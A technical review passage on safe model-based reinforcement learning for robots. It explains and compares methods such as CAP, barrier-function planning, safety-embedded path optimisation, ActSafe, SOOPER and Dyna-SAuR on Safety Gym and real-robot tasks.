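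A policy that only minimised cost would probably learn to stand still. To prevent this, Oseni and colleagues train the safe policy to imitate the control policy while keeping the estimated cost low. They use a discriminator, a network trained to output 1 for an action from the control policy and 0 for an action from the safe policy. The safe policy receives a bonus for actions with a high output and a penalty of λ times the estimated future cost. When there is no danger, the easiest way to do well is to act like the control policy. According to the paper, this worked better than more direct ways of making one policy copy another. The training also keeps λ within fixed bounds, which limits how far the penalty can outweigh the imitation bonus.

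Oseni and colleagues tested the agent only on Circle tasks, where the safe policy just has to keep the robot inside a fixed boundary. Goal tasks would be harder because a control policy that ignores cost would learn to drive straight at the goal, so the safe policy would have to steer the robot around every hazard in the way. If the safe policy only backed the robot away, the predicted cost would fall below the budget and the control policy would take over again. The robot could then go back and forth in front of the hazard, incurring little cost but making no progress.

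The switching rule also simulates only the control policy, so it can detect that the current course is dangerous but not whether the safe policy would do better. If the robot is already moving too fast to stop, or the safe policy has learned little about this part of the floor, the switch may come too late or make no difference. Simulating both policies before choosing would reduce this risk but require roughly twice the computation.

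### A safety margin that follows the real cost

Agents that add a margin to the predicted cost where the model is uncertain can become too cautious, and the right margin is hard to know in advance. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces CAP, a method that adjusts the margin during training. CAP adds $\kappa u$ to the predicted cost $\hat c$, where *u* measures the model's uncertainty, and changes κ according to the cost the agent incurs in the real environment. A simple way to do this is to update κ by the same rule as the Lagrange multiplier, using the cost of recent episodes.

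A higher multiplier gives every predicted cost more weight, whereas a higher κ mainly affects plans through places where the model's predictions are uncertain. With a step size of 0.05 and a limit of 2, an episode with a cost of 12 would raise κ from 1 to 1.5. If *u* is 0.01 per step in an unfamiliar area, the margin on a 15-step plan rises from 0.15 to 0.225. On familiar floor, where *u* is 0.001, it rises only from 0.015 to 0.0225. The agent therefore becomes less likely to enter the unfamiliar area, while its plans elsewhere hardly change.

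Ma's team proved that if the margin is large enough to cover the model's errors, a policy that keeps this inflated cost within the limit also keeps the real cost within it. They also found that CAP had fewer violations and needed fewer steps in the real environment than earlier safe methods. One task was a car-racing game with a cost function similar to the one Huang and colleagues later used for SafeDreamer.

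Adjusting κ weakens the guarantee, because κ can fall below the value that the proof requires. The rule also responds only after real violations occur. Like the Lagrange multiplier, κ falls slowly under a strict limit. With a limit of zero, it could never fall, so an early run of collisions could leave the agent permanently too cautious.

### A barrier at every planned step

A planner that rejects unsafe sequences can check a sequence only after sampling it. Younger instead uses a control barrier function, an idea from control engineering, to make safety one of the equations that the planner solves.

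A control barrier function *h* is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024, *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*). The controller has to keep the robot in safe states. Engineers usually let *h* fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If *h* could never fall, the robot could never move closer to a hazard, which would prevent it from doing much of its task.

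Younger defines *h* as the estimated distance to the nearest violation minus a buffer ε. For the predicted states $z_k$ and $z_{k+1}$ at two successive steps, his condition is

$$h(z_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(z_k),$$

with α = 0.05. The robot may use up at most 5% of its remaining distance to the buffer in one step. Suppose the buffer is 20 centimetres wide. If the robot is 70 centimetres from a hazard's edge, *h* is 50 centimetres, and the robot may come at most 2.5 centimetres closer. At 30 centimetres from the edge, *h* is 10 centimetres, and the allowance is only half a centimetre. A plan that meets the condition therefore slows down well before it reaches the buffer, which reduces the chance that the robot will be too fast to stop. If the robot is already 4 centimetres inside the buffer, the condition requires it to move at least 0.2 centimetres back towards the outside.

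The condition has to hold at every step of the plan, and the learned networks for the dynamics and the distance are too complicated to solve directly. The planner therefore solves a series of simpler problems, a technique called successive convex programming:

1. The agent takes a starting plan, either from a small sampling search or from the previous step.
2. Around this plan, it replaces each learned network with a straight-line approximation. The resulting problem is convex, which means that standard solvers can reliably find its best solution.
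3. It solves this problem, with a penalty for moving too far from the current plan.
4. It simulates the new plan in the full learned model. If the real improvement there is at least a quarter of what the approximation predicted, the agent accepts the new plan. Otherwise, it keeps the old one and doubles the penalty for moving away from it.
5. It repeats stages 2 to 4 until the plan stops changing, or up to 40 times.

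The planner can use the approximation to calculate how to change an unsafe plan. For example, a plan might break the barrier condition by 5 centimetres at its sixth step. If steering 0.1 further left at the third step would add 2 centimetres of distance, the planner can calculate that it needs to steer about 0.25 further left. A sampling planner would measure only how badly the plan had failed, so it would have to draw more sequences to try to find a better one.

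This works only if the approximations are accurate, so Younger uses smooth networks and limits how sharply their outputs can change. For one of his settings, he proves that a change of size Δ causes an error of at most 52Δ². The error is therefore at most 0.52 for a change of 0.1 and about 0.005 for a change of 0.01, which is why the planner moves in small steps. The limits also seemed to help in practice. Without them, the planner ran out of iterations on 33% to 44% of steps on PointGoal1, depending on the buffer, compared with 2% to 29% for one of the limited models.

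A planner that changes its plan in small steps will rarely turn a plan that passes a hazard on the left into one that passes it on the right, since every plan in between crosses the hazard. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting plan. When the planner always started from its previous plan, 58% of episodes ended in a violation, compared with 21% when it could also start from the result of a small sampling search.

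### Is the barrier planner safer than sampling?

Younger compared his planner with the cross-entropy method (CEM) and with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a similar method that gives better sequences more weight when it calculates the next distribution. He applied the same barrier to all three planners and gave CEM and MPPI as much computing time as his own. With a ten-step horizon, this let them draw 65,536 sequences per round, compared with 512 in the small search that starts his planner.

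In the main comparison, the 21% violation rate was only three to four percentage points below the 25% for each sampling planner, and the difference was not statistically significant. That rate came from two of the six models he trained for this horizon. Across all six, his planner's violation rate was 0.1 points below MPPI's and 0.7 points above CEM's.

The next table shows the differences on PointGoal1 with a buffer of 20 centimetres. A negative difference in violations or a positive difference in return favours the barrier planner. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

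| Horizon | Compared with | Violation rate (percentage points) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MPPI | -16.7 (-29.7 to -3.2) | -0.10 (-0.61 to 0.33) |
| 10 | CEM | -10.0 (-21.4 to 1.0) | 0.21 (-0.17 to 0.57) |
| 20 | MPPI | -3.3 (-15.4 to 6.9) | 0.65 (0.02 to 1.29) |
| 20 | CEM | -3.3 (-15.4 to 6.9) | 0.93 (0.15 to 1.71) |
| 30 | MPPI | 3.3 (-8.3 to 16.7) | 1.13 (0.40 to 1.90) |
| 30 | CEM | 3.3 (-8.3 to 16.7) | 0.98 (0.07 to 1.91) |

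Each planner ran 30 episodes per horizon, so a difference of 3.3 points is one episode. The only significant difference in violations is from MPPI at ten steps. Younger made 20 such comparisons across the two tasks and five buffer widths, and we would expect one in 20 to look significant by chance.

The differences in return at the longer horizons are more convincing, but they depend on the decision to match computing time. At 20 steps, the barrier planner had a return of 2.3. CEM had a return of 2.6 when it drew only 512 sequences per round, but about 1.4 when it drew 95,040. The extra search seems to have lowered CEM's return, perhaps because it found more plans that the model overrated, though with 30 episodes the drop could partly be luck. At 30 steps, the barrier planner had a return of 2.3, compared with 1.6 for MPPI and 1.2 for CEM with 512 sequences, and only the difference from CEM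 was significant.

The barrier planner is also slow. It took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per action when planning 10 steps ahead, 2.2 seconds for 20 steps and 3.6 seconds for 30. The sampling planners took about 0.03 seconds to plan 10 steps ahead with 512 sequences. A robot moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel 36 centimetres in 3.6 seconds, nearly the width of a hazard.

The barrier planner does provide information about its plans. If it converges and the plan meets the barrier condition, the plan is safe in the model and no small change would improve it. On PointGoal1, this was true of 97% of steps without a buffer and 58% with a buffer of half a metre. The share fell to 53% at 20 steps and 32% at 30. If the planner converges on a plan that still breaks the condition, there is probably no safe plan nearby. A sampling planner cannot establish this. Younger suggests using the barrier planner's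 result to trigger a backup controller, which could help with the many collisions that followed a failed barrier test.

The method needs recorded data that contain violations as well as safe driving, so it could not use the recordings that Xue and colleagues describe, in which an operator always steps in before a collision. Every observation must also include the measured distance to the nearest hazard, which a camera image would not supply directly. The tests used only the Point robot, and calculating a plan might have a larger advantage over sampling if the robot had more motors, as Ant does.

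### Leaving the path to an optimiser

If the agent knows where the hazards are, it can leave obstacle avoidance to an ordinary path planner and learn only the rest of the task. Yang and colleagues' version, which they call a safety-embedded Markov decision process, has three layers. A policy chooses a nearby point as the robot's subgoal, an optimiser plans a path of 30 waypoints towards it, and a controller drives the robot along the path.

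The optimiser looks for a path that ends as close to the subgoal as possible. The path must start at the robot's position, be smooth and stay at least a set distance from every obstacle. For a waypoint at distance *D* from an obstacle and a minimum distance *m*, the penalty is $(m-D)^2$ if *D* is less than *m*, and zero otherwise. During testing, the optimiser raises the weight on the penalties until it finds a path without violations. The path doesn't have to reach the subgoal, so if the policy picks a point inside a hazard, the path stops short of the hazard.

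The policy learns from reward alone, with no cost penalty that could favour standing still. This removes the conflict that makes many safe agents stop moving. If the policy picks a dangerous subgoal, the optimiser alters the path, and the policy gets less reward because the robot does not reach the subgoal. Over time, the policy learns to choose subgoals that the robot can reach safely.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Push tasks with a cost limit of zero. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the share of episodes in which the robot pushed the box to the goal, and then the average cost. The Mass robot can move directly in any direction.

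| Task | Safety-embedded agent | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassPush1 | 55% / 0 | 11% / 28.0 | 1% / 1.4 | 5% / 0 |
| PointPush1 | 84% / 0 | 77% / 5.0 | 0% / 8.3 | 8% / 1.4 |
| CarPush1 | 88% / 0 | 83% / 14.4 | 2% / 2.3 | 11% / 3.6 |
| AntPush1 | 79% / 0.5 | 2% / 9.4 | 0% / 0 | 0% / 0 |
| PointPush2 | 57% / 0 | 40% / 27.4 | 3% / 4.8 | 2% / 4.7 |
| CarPush2 | 58% / 0.3 | 38% / 41.6 | 1% / 54.0 | 0% / 7.3 |

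The safety-embedded agent had the highest success rate on every task and almost no cost. CPO came close on PointPush1 and CarPush1, but only by driving through hazards. Episodes in this test ended as soon as the box reached the goal, so successful robots had less time to make mistakes. In a second test, the robot received new goals until the 1,000 steps were over. The safety-embedded agent's average cost still stayed below 0.5 on every task. On PointPush1, CPO earned slightly more reward than the safety-embedded agent (5.5 compared with 5.3), but its cost rose to 16.5.

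The safety-embedded agent also needed less training. Its policy trained for 9 million steps, and its controller trained for another million. CPO and the two Lagrangian methods trained for 60 million steps on every task except AntPush1, where they had 10 million.

To test whether the optimiser was necessary, Yang and colleagues replaced it with a PPO-Lagrangian agent that learned to reach subgoals safely. On PointPush1, the reward fell from 5.7 to -0.9 and the cost rose from 0 to 24. With Mass, the reward rose from 4.3 to 14.6, but the cost rose from 0 to 40. Splitting the task into subgoals was therefore not enough. The lower layer also had to avoid obstacles reliably, which PPO-Lagrangian did not do even over short distances.

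The method also worked on a real robot arm, which pushed a box around marked hazards to the goal in eight out of ten attempts without any violations. In the other two, the arm ran out of time or got stuck near an obstacle. It failed to make progress in those attempts, but it had not learned to avoid the task.

Much of this success depends on information that the other agents did not have. The optimiser is given a cost function that specifies which objects are dangerous and how close the robot may come to them, along with noisy measurements of their positions. CPO and the Lagrangian methods had to learn from experience what causes cost. Yang and colleagues describe the known cost function as a strong additional assumption, but a reasonable one for robots that only have to avoid obstacles. Replacing the noisy measurements with exact positions raised the reward from 4.3 to 10.0 for the Mass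 robot but hardly changed it for Point.

The optimiser does not model the robot's motors or momentum either. It assumes that the robot can follow any sufficiently smooth path, so the robot may drift off the planned one. It also checks for collisions only at the waypoints, so the robot may clip a hazard between them. To allow for these errors, the agent keeps farther from obstacles than the task requires. Reducing that distance after training can raise the reward, but also the cost. The optimiser also treats every obstacle as stationary. In the Button task, a gremlin could move into a path that was clear when the optimiser planned it, and the agent replans only every ten steps.

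## Can an agent stay safe while it is still learning its model?

On SafetyPointGoal1, SPOWL learned to avoid nearly all violations, but only after tens of thousands of unsafe steps. Those steps do no harm in a simulator, but an agent that learns on a real robot has to avoid most of them. This is hard because the agent needs data from near hazards to make its model accurate there, but it needs an accurate model to collect that data safely.

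The problem is easier if the agent already knows which places are unsafe. A Safety Gym hazard is only a marked patch of floor, so the robot brakes and turns there as it does in an empty corner. The agent can practise in the corner until it predicts its stopping distance well, and only then drive closer to a hazard. But it cannot learn in the corner that hazards cause cost, so either the designer supplies the cost function or the agent has to learn it from previously recorded collisions.

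### Exploring within a set of safe policies

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that starts with at least one safe policy and gradually learns which other policies are safe. The first policy might come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. The paper treats a starting point of this kind as unavoidable, because an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings cannot tell a safe action from an unsafe one.

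In its idealised form, ActSafe models the dynamics with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical method that predicts the next state and also estimates its own uncertainty, which is low near the recorded data and high far from them. If $\mu_n(s,a)$ is the prediction after *n* episodes and $\sigma_n(s,a)$ is the uncertainty, the agent treats a model *f* as plausible if, for every state and action,

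$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a),$$

where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the margin. The agent then judges each policy by its pessimistic cost $P_n(\pi)$, the highest expected cost in any plausible model. Each episode has four stages:

1. The agent calculates the pessimistic cost of the policies in its safe set.
2. It adds a new policy π to the set if some safe policy π′ satisfies $P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$. Here *d* is the cost limit, and *D* is an upper bound on the extra cost that could result from the difference between the two policies' actions.
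3. From the safe set, it chooses the policy that should take the robot through the situations where the model is most uncertain. It ignores the task's reward.
4. It runs this policy for one episode and updates the model.

After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

Suppose the cost limit is 5 and the agent has a safe policy with a pessimistic cost of 3. A policy that cuts corners slightly, with *D* = 1.5, has a total of 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so it joins the set of policies the agent may try. A bolder policy with *D* = 4 has a total of 7 and is excluded. Several episodes later, the model is more certain, and the pessimistic cost of the original policy has fallen to 0.5. The bolder policy's total is now 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, so the agent may try it.

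The third stage is the main difference from LAMBDA, an earlier agent by some of the same researchers, which is also pessimistic about cost but explores in search of reward. For example, the robot might know a safe detour, while a shorter route between two hazards would pass 15 centimetres from each. If the model's predicted position could be wrong by 20 centimetres, the short route looks unsafe. An agent that explores for reward will keep driving the detour, where its model is already accurate, and may never learn enough to show that the short route is safe. If the agent seeks out uncertainty instead, it will try sharp turns on open floor. Once this has reduced the possible error to 10 centimetres, the agent can judge the short route safe.

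### What the ActSafe proof requires

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs while learning has an expected cost within the limit. They also prove that the agent eventually finds a policy whose reward is within a chosen margin ε of the best it could reach by expanding its initial set of safe policies a given number of times. The agent may never find the best policy overall, because it can't reach a better policy if every chain of small changes from a known safe policy passes through unsafe ones.

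The guarantee covers expected cost, so under a limit of 25 the robot may still drive through hazards. It assumes that the true dynamics are always among the plausible models and that the cost is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the robot's state changes the cost only slightly. Safety Gym's usual cost violates the second assumption because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a hazard's edge.

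Even where the conditions hold, the numbers are impractical for long episodes. The main part of *D* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} T\,C_{\max}\,\min\left\{\frac{L_f\,\|\pi'(s_t)-\pi(s_t)\|}{\sigma},\,1\right\}\right],$$

where *T* is the episode length, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step, $L_f$ the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and σ the size of the random noise. The episode length counts twice, since the policies may differ at every step and each difference may affect all the later costs. Take an episode of 1,000 steps with a maximum cost of 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and noise of 0.01. If two policies' actions differ by just 0.0001 at each step, *D* is about 10,000, although no episode can cost more than 1,000. The safe set would hardly grow at all. The number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows with at least the sixth power of *T*, so doubling the episode length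 would require at least 64 times as many.

As and colleagues acknowledge that the idealised algorithm is hard to implement when states and actions are continuous. In their tests with Gaussian processes, they replaced the safe set with a large penalty on plans whose worst simulated run exceeded the limit. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum without spinning it too fast and to swing up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far from the centre. In both tasks, the cost rises gradually past a threshold, as the proof requires. ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average prediction did, as did OPAX, which explores in the same way but without a safety constraint. Because of its caution, ActSafe reached a lower reward afterwards than the other two agents.

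### ActSafe with camera images

For Safety Gym, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural world models that work from images. They add a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost, and they tune the multiple by experiment instead of deriving it from the theory. The agent also enforces the limit with a logarithmic barrier in place of a Lagrange multiplier. In its simplest form, this means maximising

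$$J_R + \eta \ln(d - J_C),$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the policy's estimated reward and cost and η is a small constant. The price of a little more cost is then η/(d − $J_C$). With a limit of 25, the price is 0.1η at a cost of 15, η at 24 and 10η at 24.9, so it rises steeply before the agent reaches the limit. A Lagrange multiplier normally starts to rise only once the agent is over the limit. In theory the barrier keeps every update within the limit, but only if the estimates of cost are unbiased, and a learned model cannot guarantee that.

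An untrained neural network cannot usefully predict danger, so the agent first collects 200,000 steps during which its safety does not count. As and colleagues gave their comparison agents the same warm-up. All the agents then trained with the Point robot under a limit of 25, for a total of 5 million steps.

After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA, CPO and the BSRP-Lag variant of SafeDreamer. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA and generally more than BSRP-Lag. With the four-legged Doggo robot, ActSafe again stayed safe and earned moderately less than LAMBDA. None of the comparison agents learned the Push task with Doggo, so As and colleagues left it out.

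The barrier seems to explain a good part of this. When As and colleagues replaced it with the augmented Lagrangian that LAMBDA uses, ActSafe no longer stayed within the limit throughout learning, even with the same warm-up data. The barrier version was safer but earned slightly less reward.

A cautious agent that explores only for reward might idle when rewards are rare. To test this, As and colleagues changed three Safety Gym tasks so that the robot got little or no reward for approaching its target from a distance. ActSafe did far better than a version that pursued reward from the start, and it broke the limit only once, on the Goal task. Its objective of reducing uncertainty gives the robot an incentive to move even when the task provides no reward.

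Safety constraints can even speed up exploration. In another task with rare rewards, the agent had to swing up a pole while keeping its cart near the centre. ActSafe learned the task after 1 million exploratory steps. OPAX needed more, apparently because it was free to explore a much larger area, most of it useless for the task. It succeeded with 1.25 million steps but broke the constraint along the way.

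### Falling back on a cautious policy

ActSafe ignores the task in its first phase, so it could perform very badly during that time. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, an agent that works on the task from the beginning and switches to a cautious older policy whenever the new one seems too risky. The older policy, called the prior, must satisfy the cost limit in every model that the agent considers plausible at the start, but it does not have to be good at the task.

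At each step, the new policy proposes an action $a_t$. The agent carries it out only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The first term is the discounted cost so far in the episode. *Q* is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior for the rest of the episode. If the sum reaches the limit *d*, the agent uses the prior's action instead.

Suppose the limit is 5, the robot has incurred a cost of 2, and discounting is negligible. The new policy proposes steering between two hazards. If the prior took over right after that, the estimated further cost would be 1.5. The total would be 3.5, which is under the limit, so the robot goes ahead. On the next step the new policy proposes accelerating, which would raise the estimated further cost under the prior to 3.4. The total would then be 5.4, which is over the limit, so the prior takes over.

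Nightmare Dreamer decides when to switch policies based only on where its ordinary policy is likely to lead. SOOPER estimates how well the prior policy could do after each proposed action, which should let it switch to the prior while the prior can still keep the agent safe.

Discounting weakens the rule late in an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less than 0.7% of an immediate one, so a robot could incur many costs that late without exceeding a discounted limit. The theoretical guarantee covers only the discounted cost, but the experiments measure the undiscounted total.

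The agent trains its new policy inside the learned model, where risky behaviour does no damage. A simulated episode ends when the rule would hand control to the prior, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from there. If the prior would earn 3 from some position and the new policy could safely earn 8, handing over reduces the agent's reward by 5. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations that trigger the prior, and the designer does not have to choose a penalty. Unless the prior itself does nothing, idling is also less attractive than under a heavy cost penalty, because an idle agent would give up the reward that the prior can earn.

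The proof relies on much the same assumptions as ActSafe's, including a calibrated model and a Lipschitz cost, as well as a safe prior. To make *Q* pessimistic enough, the agent adds the model's uncertainty to the cost, multiplied by

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where *m* is the number of state variables, σ is the noise, β is the width of the model's margin, and $\bar C$ is a constant at least as large as the highest cost per step. With $\bar C$ = 1, γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 1 and noise of 0.1, λ is 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 3 to the predicted cost of each step, when the real cost can't be more than 1. An agent with such a margin would let the prior drive nearly all the time.

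The neural-network version uses an ensemble. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* tests several values of λ on a cart-and-pole task. Higher values made the agent satisfy the constraint more consistently but earn somewhat less reward.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

SOOPER's main experiments cover five simulated tasks, including a Safety Gym Goal task, a walking humanoid and a race car. In each task, the prior had learned under slightly different physics from those in the test. SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and no other method that did so on a given task clearly beat it on reward. The other methods include two standard ways of training under a cost limit and SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy. All the agents started from the same prior. The experiments didn't include ActSafe or SafeDreamer, so we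 can't use them to rank SOOPER against either method.

SOOPER also learned to drive a real remote-controlled car to a goal behind three tyres. The controller made 60 decisions per second, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. The cost of hitting a tyre rose with the car's kinetic energy. The prior came from a simulator. In five runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

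The choice of prior affects how fast the agent learns. One test on SafetyPointGoal1 halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. SOOPER's prior had learned to reach goals of the normal size. SAILR started its new policy from the same prior but used a simple braking rule as its backup. Braking kept the robot within the limit, but SAILR learned more slowly than SOOPER. When the new policy started from scratch, it did not master the task within 200 episodes with either backup.

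A weak prior does not necessarily limit the agent permanently. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* tests SOOPER on SafetyPointGoal2 with three priors that differ in how cautious they are, and SOOPER reached about the same final performance from each. It also used its prior less often as training continued, partly because its simulated episodes end when the prior takes over. Without these early endings, the agent got no signal that it was relying on the prior, and its cost remained high on the cart-and-pole and race-car tasks.

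### A learned filter for unsafe actions

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes Dyna-SAuR, an agent that learns a filter to replace unsafe actions with nearby safe ones. The agent doesn't need a safe starting policy or a backup, but the designer has to specify which states count as failures and supply some initial data.

For each state, the filter draws a straight boundary through the space of possible actions and allows only those on one side. The filter's output is a vector *u* with a length between 0 and 1, which gives the rule

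$$w^\top a \ge b, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad b = (2\|u\|_2 - 1)\,\|w\|_1.$$

The direction of *u* determines which actions are safe, and its length determines how many. The filter allows nearly all actions when the length is close to 0 and almost none when it is close to 1.

The Point robot has two controls, force and steering. If *u* = (−0.6, 0), then *w* = (−1, 0) and *b* = 0.2, so the force must be −0.2 or lower and the robot has to brake. If its policy outputs a force of 0.5 and a steering value of 0.3, the filter changes the action to the nearest permitted one, (−0.2, 0.3).

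A single straight boundary between allowed and forbidden controls cannot allow sharp turns both left and right while forbidding everything in between. A robot that faces a hazard head-on and can avoid it only by turning sharply would therefore lose one of its two ways around it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* assumes that each control affects the next state in proportion to its size, and leaves other systems to future work.

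The agent trains the filter entirely inside its learned model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each simulated step on which the robot is safe and the model's uncertainty is low. If either condition fails, the episode ends with a penalty of 100. Treating high uncertainty as a failure keeps the robot in places where the model's predictions are more certain. A small penalty on the length of *u* also reduces unnecessary blocking. Without this penalty, the filter still prevented failures, but the agent earned less reward.

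With the filter in place, the agent trains its ordinary policy and collects 40,000 real steps. It then retrains the model on the larger dataset. The region where the model is certain should grow, so the next filter can be less strict.

Unlike ActSafe, which looks for uncertainty, Dyna-SAuR avoids it, so it expands its safe region only through random variation in its actions and whatever its policy tries. This worked with CartPole, where a cart had to travel almost to the end of its track without letting its pole tilt too far. The initial data came from near the centre, and the agent extended its range a little in each round. With Walker, a two-legged robot with six motors, performance was good from early on but then stopped improving. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes this slow expansion in complex systems as a limitation and suggests more active exploration as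 a remedy.

### The hundredfold reduction in failures

The reported reduction in failures by a factor of at least 100 comes from CartPole and Walker, neither of which has hazards to steer around. A failure in CartPole meant tilting the pole too far or running off the track. In Walker, it meant leaning too far or moving the body too high or too low. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten CartPole runs. It also earned more reward on CartPole than PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL, an earlier method that learns the same type of filter. On Walker, it earned about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. A model-based agent with no safety mechanism earned the most reward on both tasks.

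These counts leave out the initial data, which came from partly random actions with no safety constraint. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 such steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, as many as it would collect in 100 rounds of its own training. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL had the same number of steps before their failures were counted, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But on a real walking robot, most of the damage could happen during those 4 million steps.

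The filter also depends on how well the model's uncertainty estimates reflect its actual errors. On CartPole, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* compares the predictions of five successive models with the true next states. Wherever a model's uncertainty was low enough for the filter to rely on it, its prediction was close to the true state. The models were also accurate over a considerably larger area than the filter used. This made the filter stricter than necessary, which is safer than relying on inaccurate predictions. CartPole is a fairly easy test because the cart's physics are the same along the whole track. Cao and Bansal's slippery region was a harder test, and the networks agreed on wrong predictions there.

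### Making the mistakes in a simulator

An agent can also train first in a simulator, where collisions are harmless, and move to the real robot once it drives well. But no simulator matches reality exactly, so a policy that passes 5 centimetres from a simulated hazard may hit the real one.

SOOPER trains its priors for the simulated tasks in many versions of the simulator to keep the agent safe under physics it can't predict exactly. For the Point robot, the versions differ in how strongly the motors respond. The agent adds to the cost wherever the versions produce different next states. If a sharp turn at high speed takes the robot to much the same place in every version, the turn adds no extra cost. If the results are spread over 30 centimetres, the agent learns to slow down before turning.

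As and colleagues tested a similar approach with ActSafe. They trained the agent for 300,000 steps on a Goal task, then changed the strength of its motors or the friction-like damping of the floor. ActSafe adapted safely when it used both its barrier and its pessimism about cost, but not always without them. Pessimism sometimes reduced the reward, so the designer has to choose how much to use based on how far the simulator can be trusted.

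These tests are somewhat artificial because the researchers chose the differences themselves, and a real floor may differ in a way that none of the simulated versions cover. SOOPER's simulated race car is a harder test. The prior learned from a simple car model that leaves out tyre grip, and the agent then had to drive a simulated car that includes it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* also added random disturbances to the controls, up to an eighth of their full range, that the priors had not been trained on. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks without losing much reward.

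### What the violation counts leave out

All these agents learn from some data before the experimenters start to hold them to the safety limit. The amounts differ widely.

| Experiment | Earlier data (steps) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, Safety Gym | 200,000 | Warm-up in the same environment |
| ActSafe, changed physics | 300,000 | Training before the change |
| SOOPER, SafetyPointGoal1 | 2,000,000 | Fixed set of recordings |
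| SOOPER, real car, second test | 25,000 | Real driving by a simulator-trained policy |
| Dyna-SAuR, CartPole | 30,000 | Balancing controller with random actions mixed in |
| Dyna-SAuR, Walker | 4,000,000 | Partly trained policy with random actions mixed in |

The cost rate that Ray and colleagues proposed covers all of training, so it would include any warm-up. Including the warm-up may make little difference for ActSafe. If the robot had a cost of 50 per episode during its 200 warm-up episodes, it would be in violation for 10,000 steps. Over 5 million steps, that adds 0.002 to the cost rate, compared with the 0.025 that a limit of 25 allows. It is also far fewer than the roughly 66,500 steps SPOWL spent in violation on SafetyPointGoal1, though the two agents trained on different inputs. With Walker, the initial data could easily account for more of the cost than all the training that followed.

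The second race-car test comes closest to solving the problem on a real machine, although the car still depended on a simulator for its first safe drive. A policy trained in the simulator to be cautious drove the real car for roughly ten minutes to collect the 25,000 steps. The agent learned a new prior from these recordings alone, adding a penalty wherever its model was uncertain. SOOPER then improved on that prior in five runs and again kept the cost within the limit.
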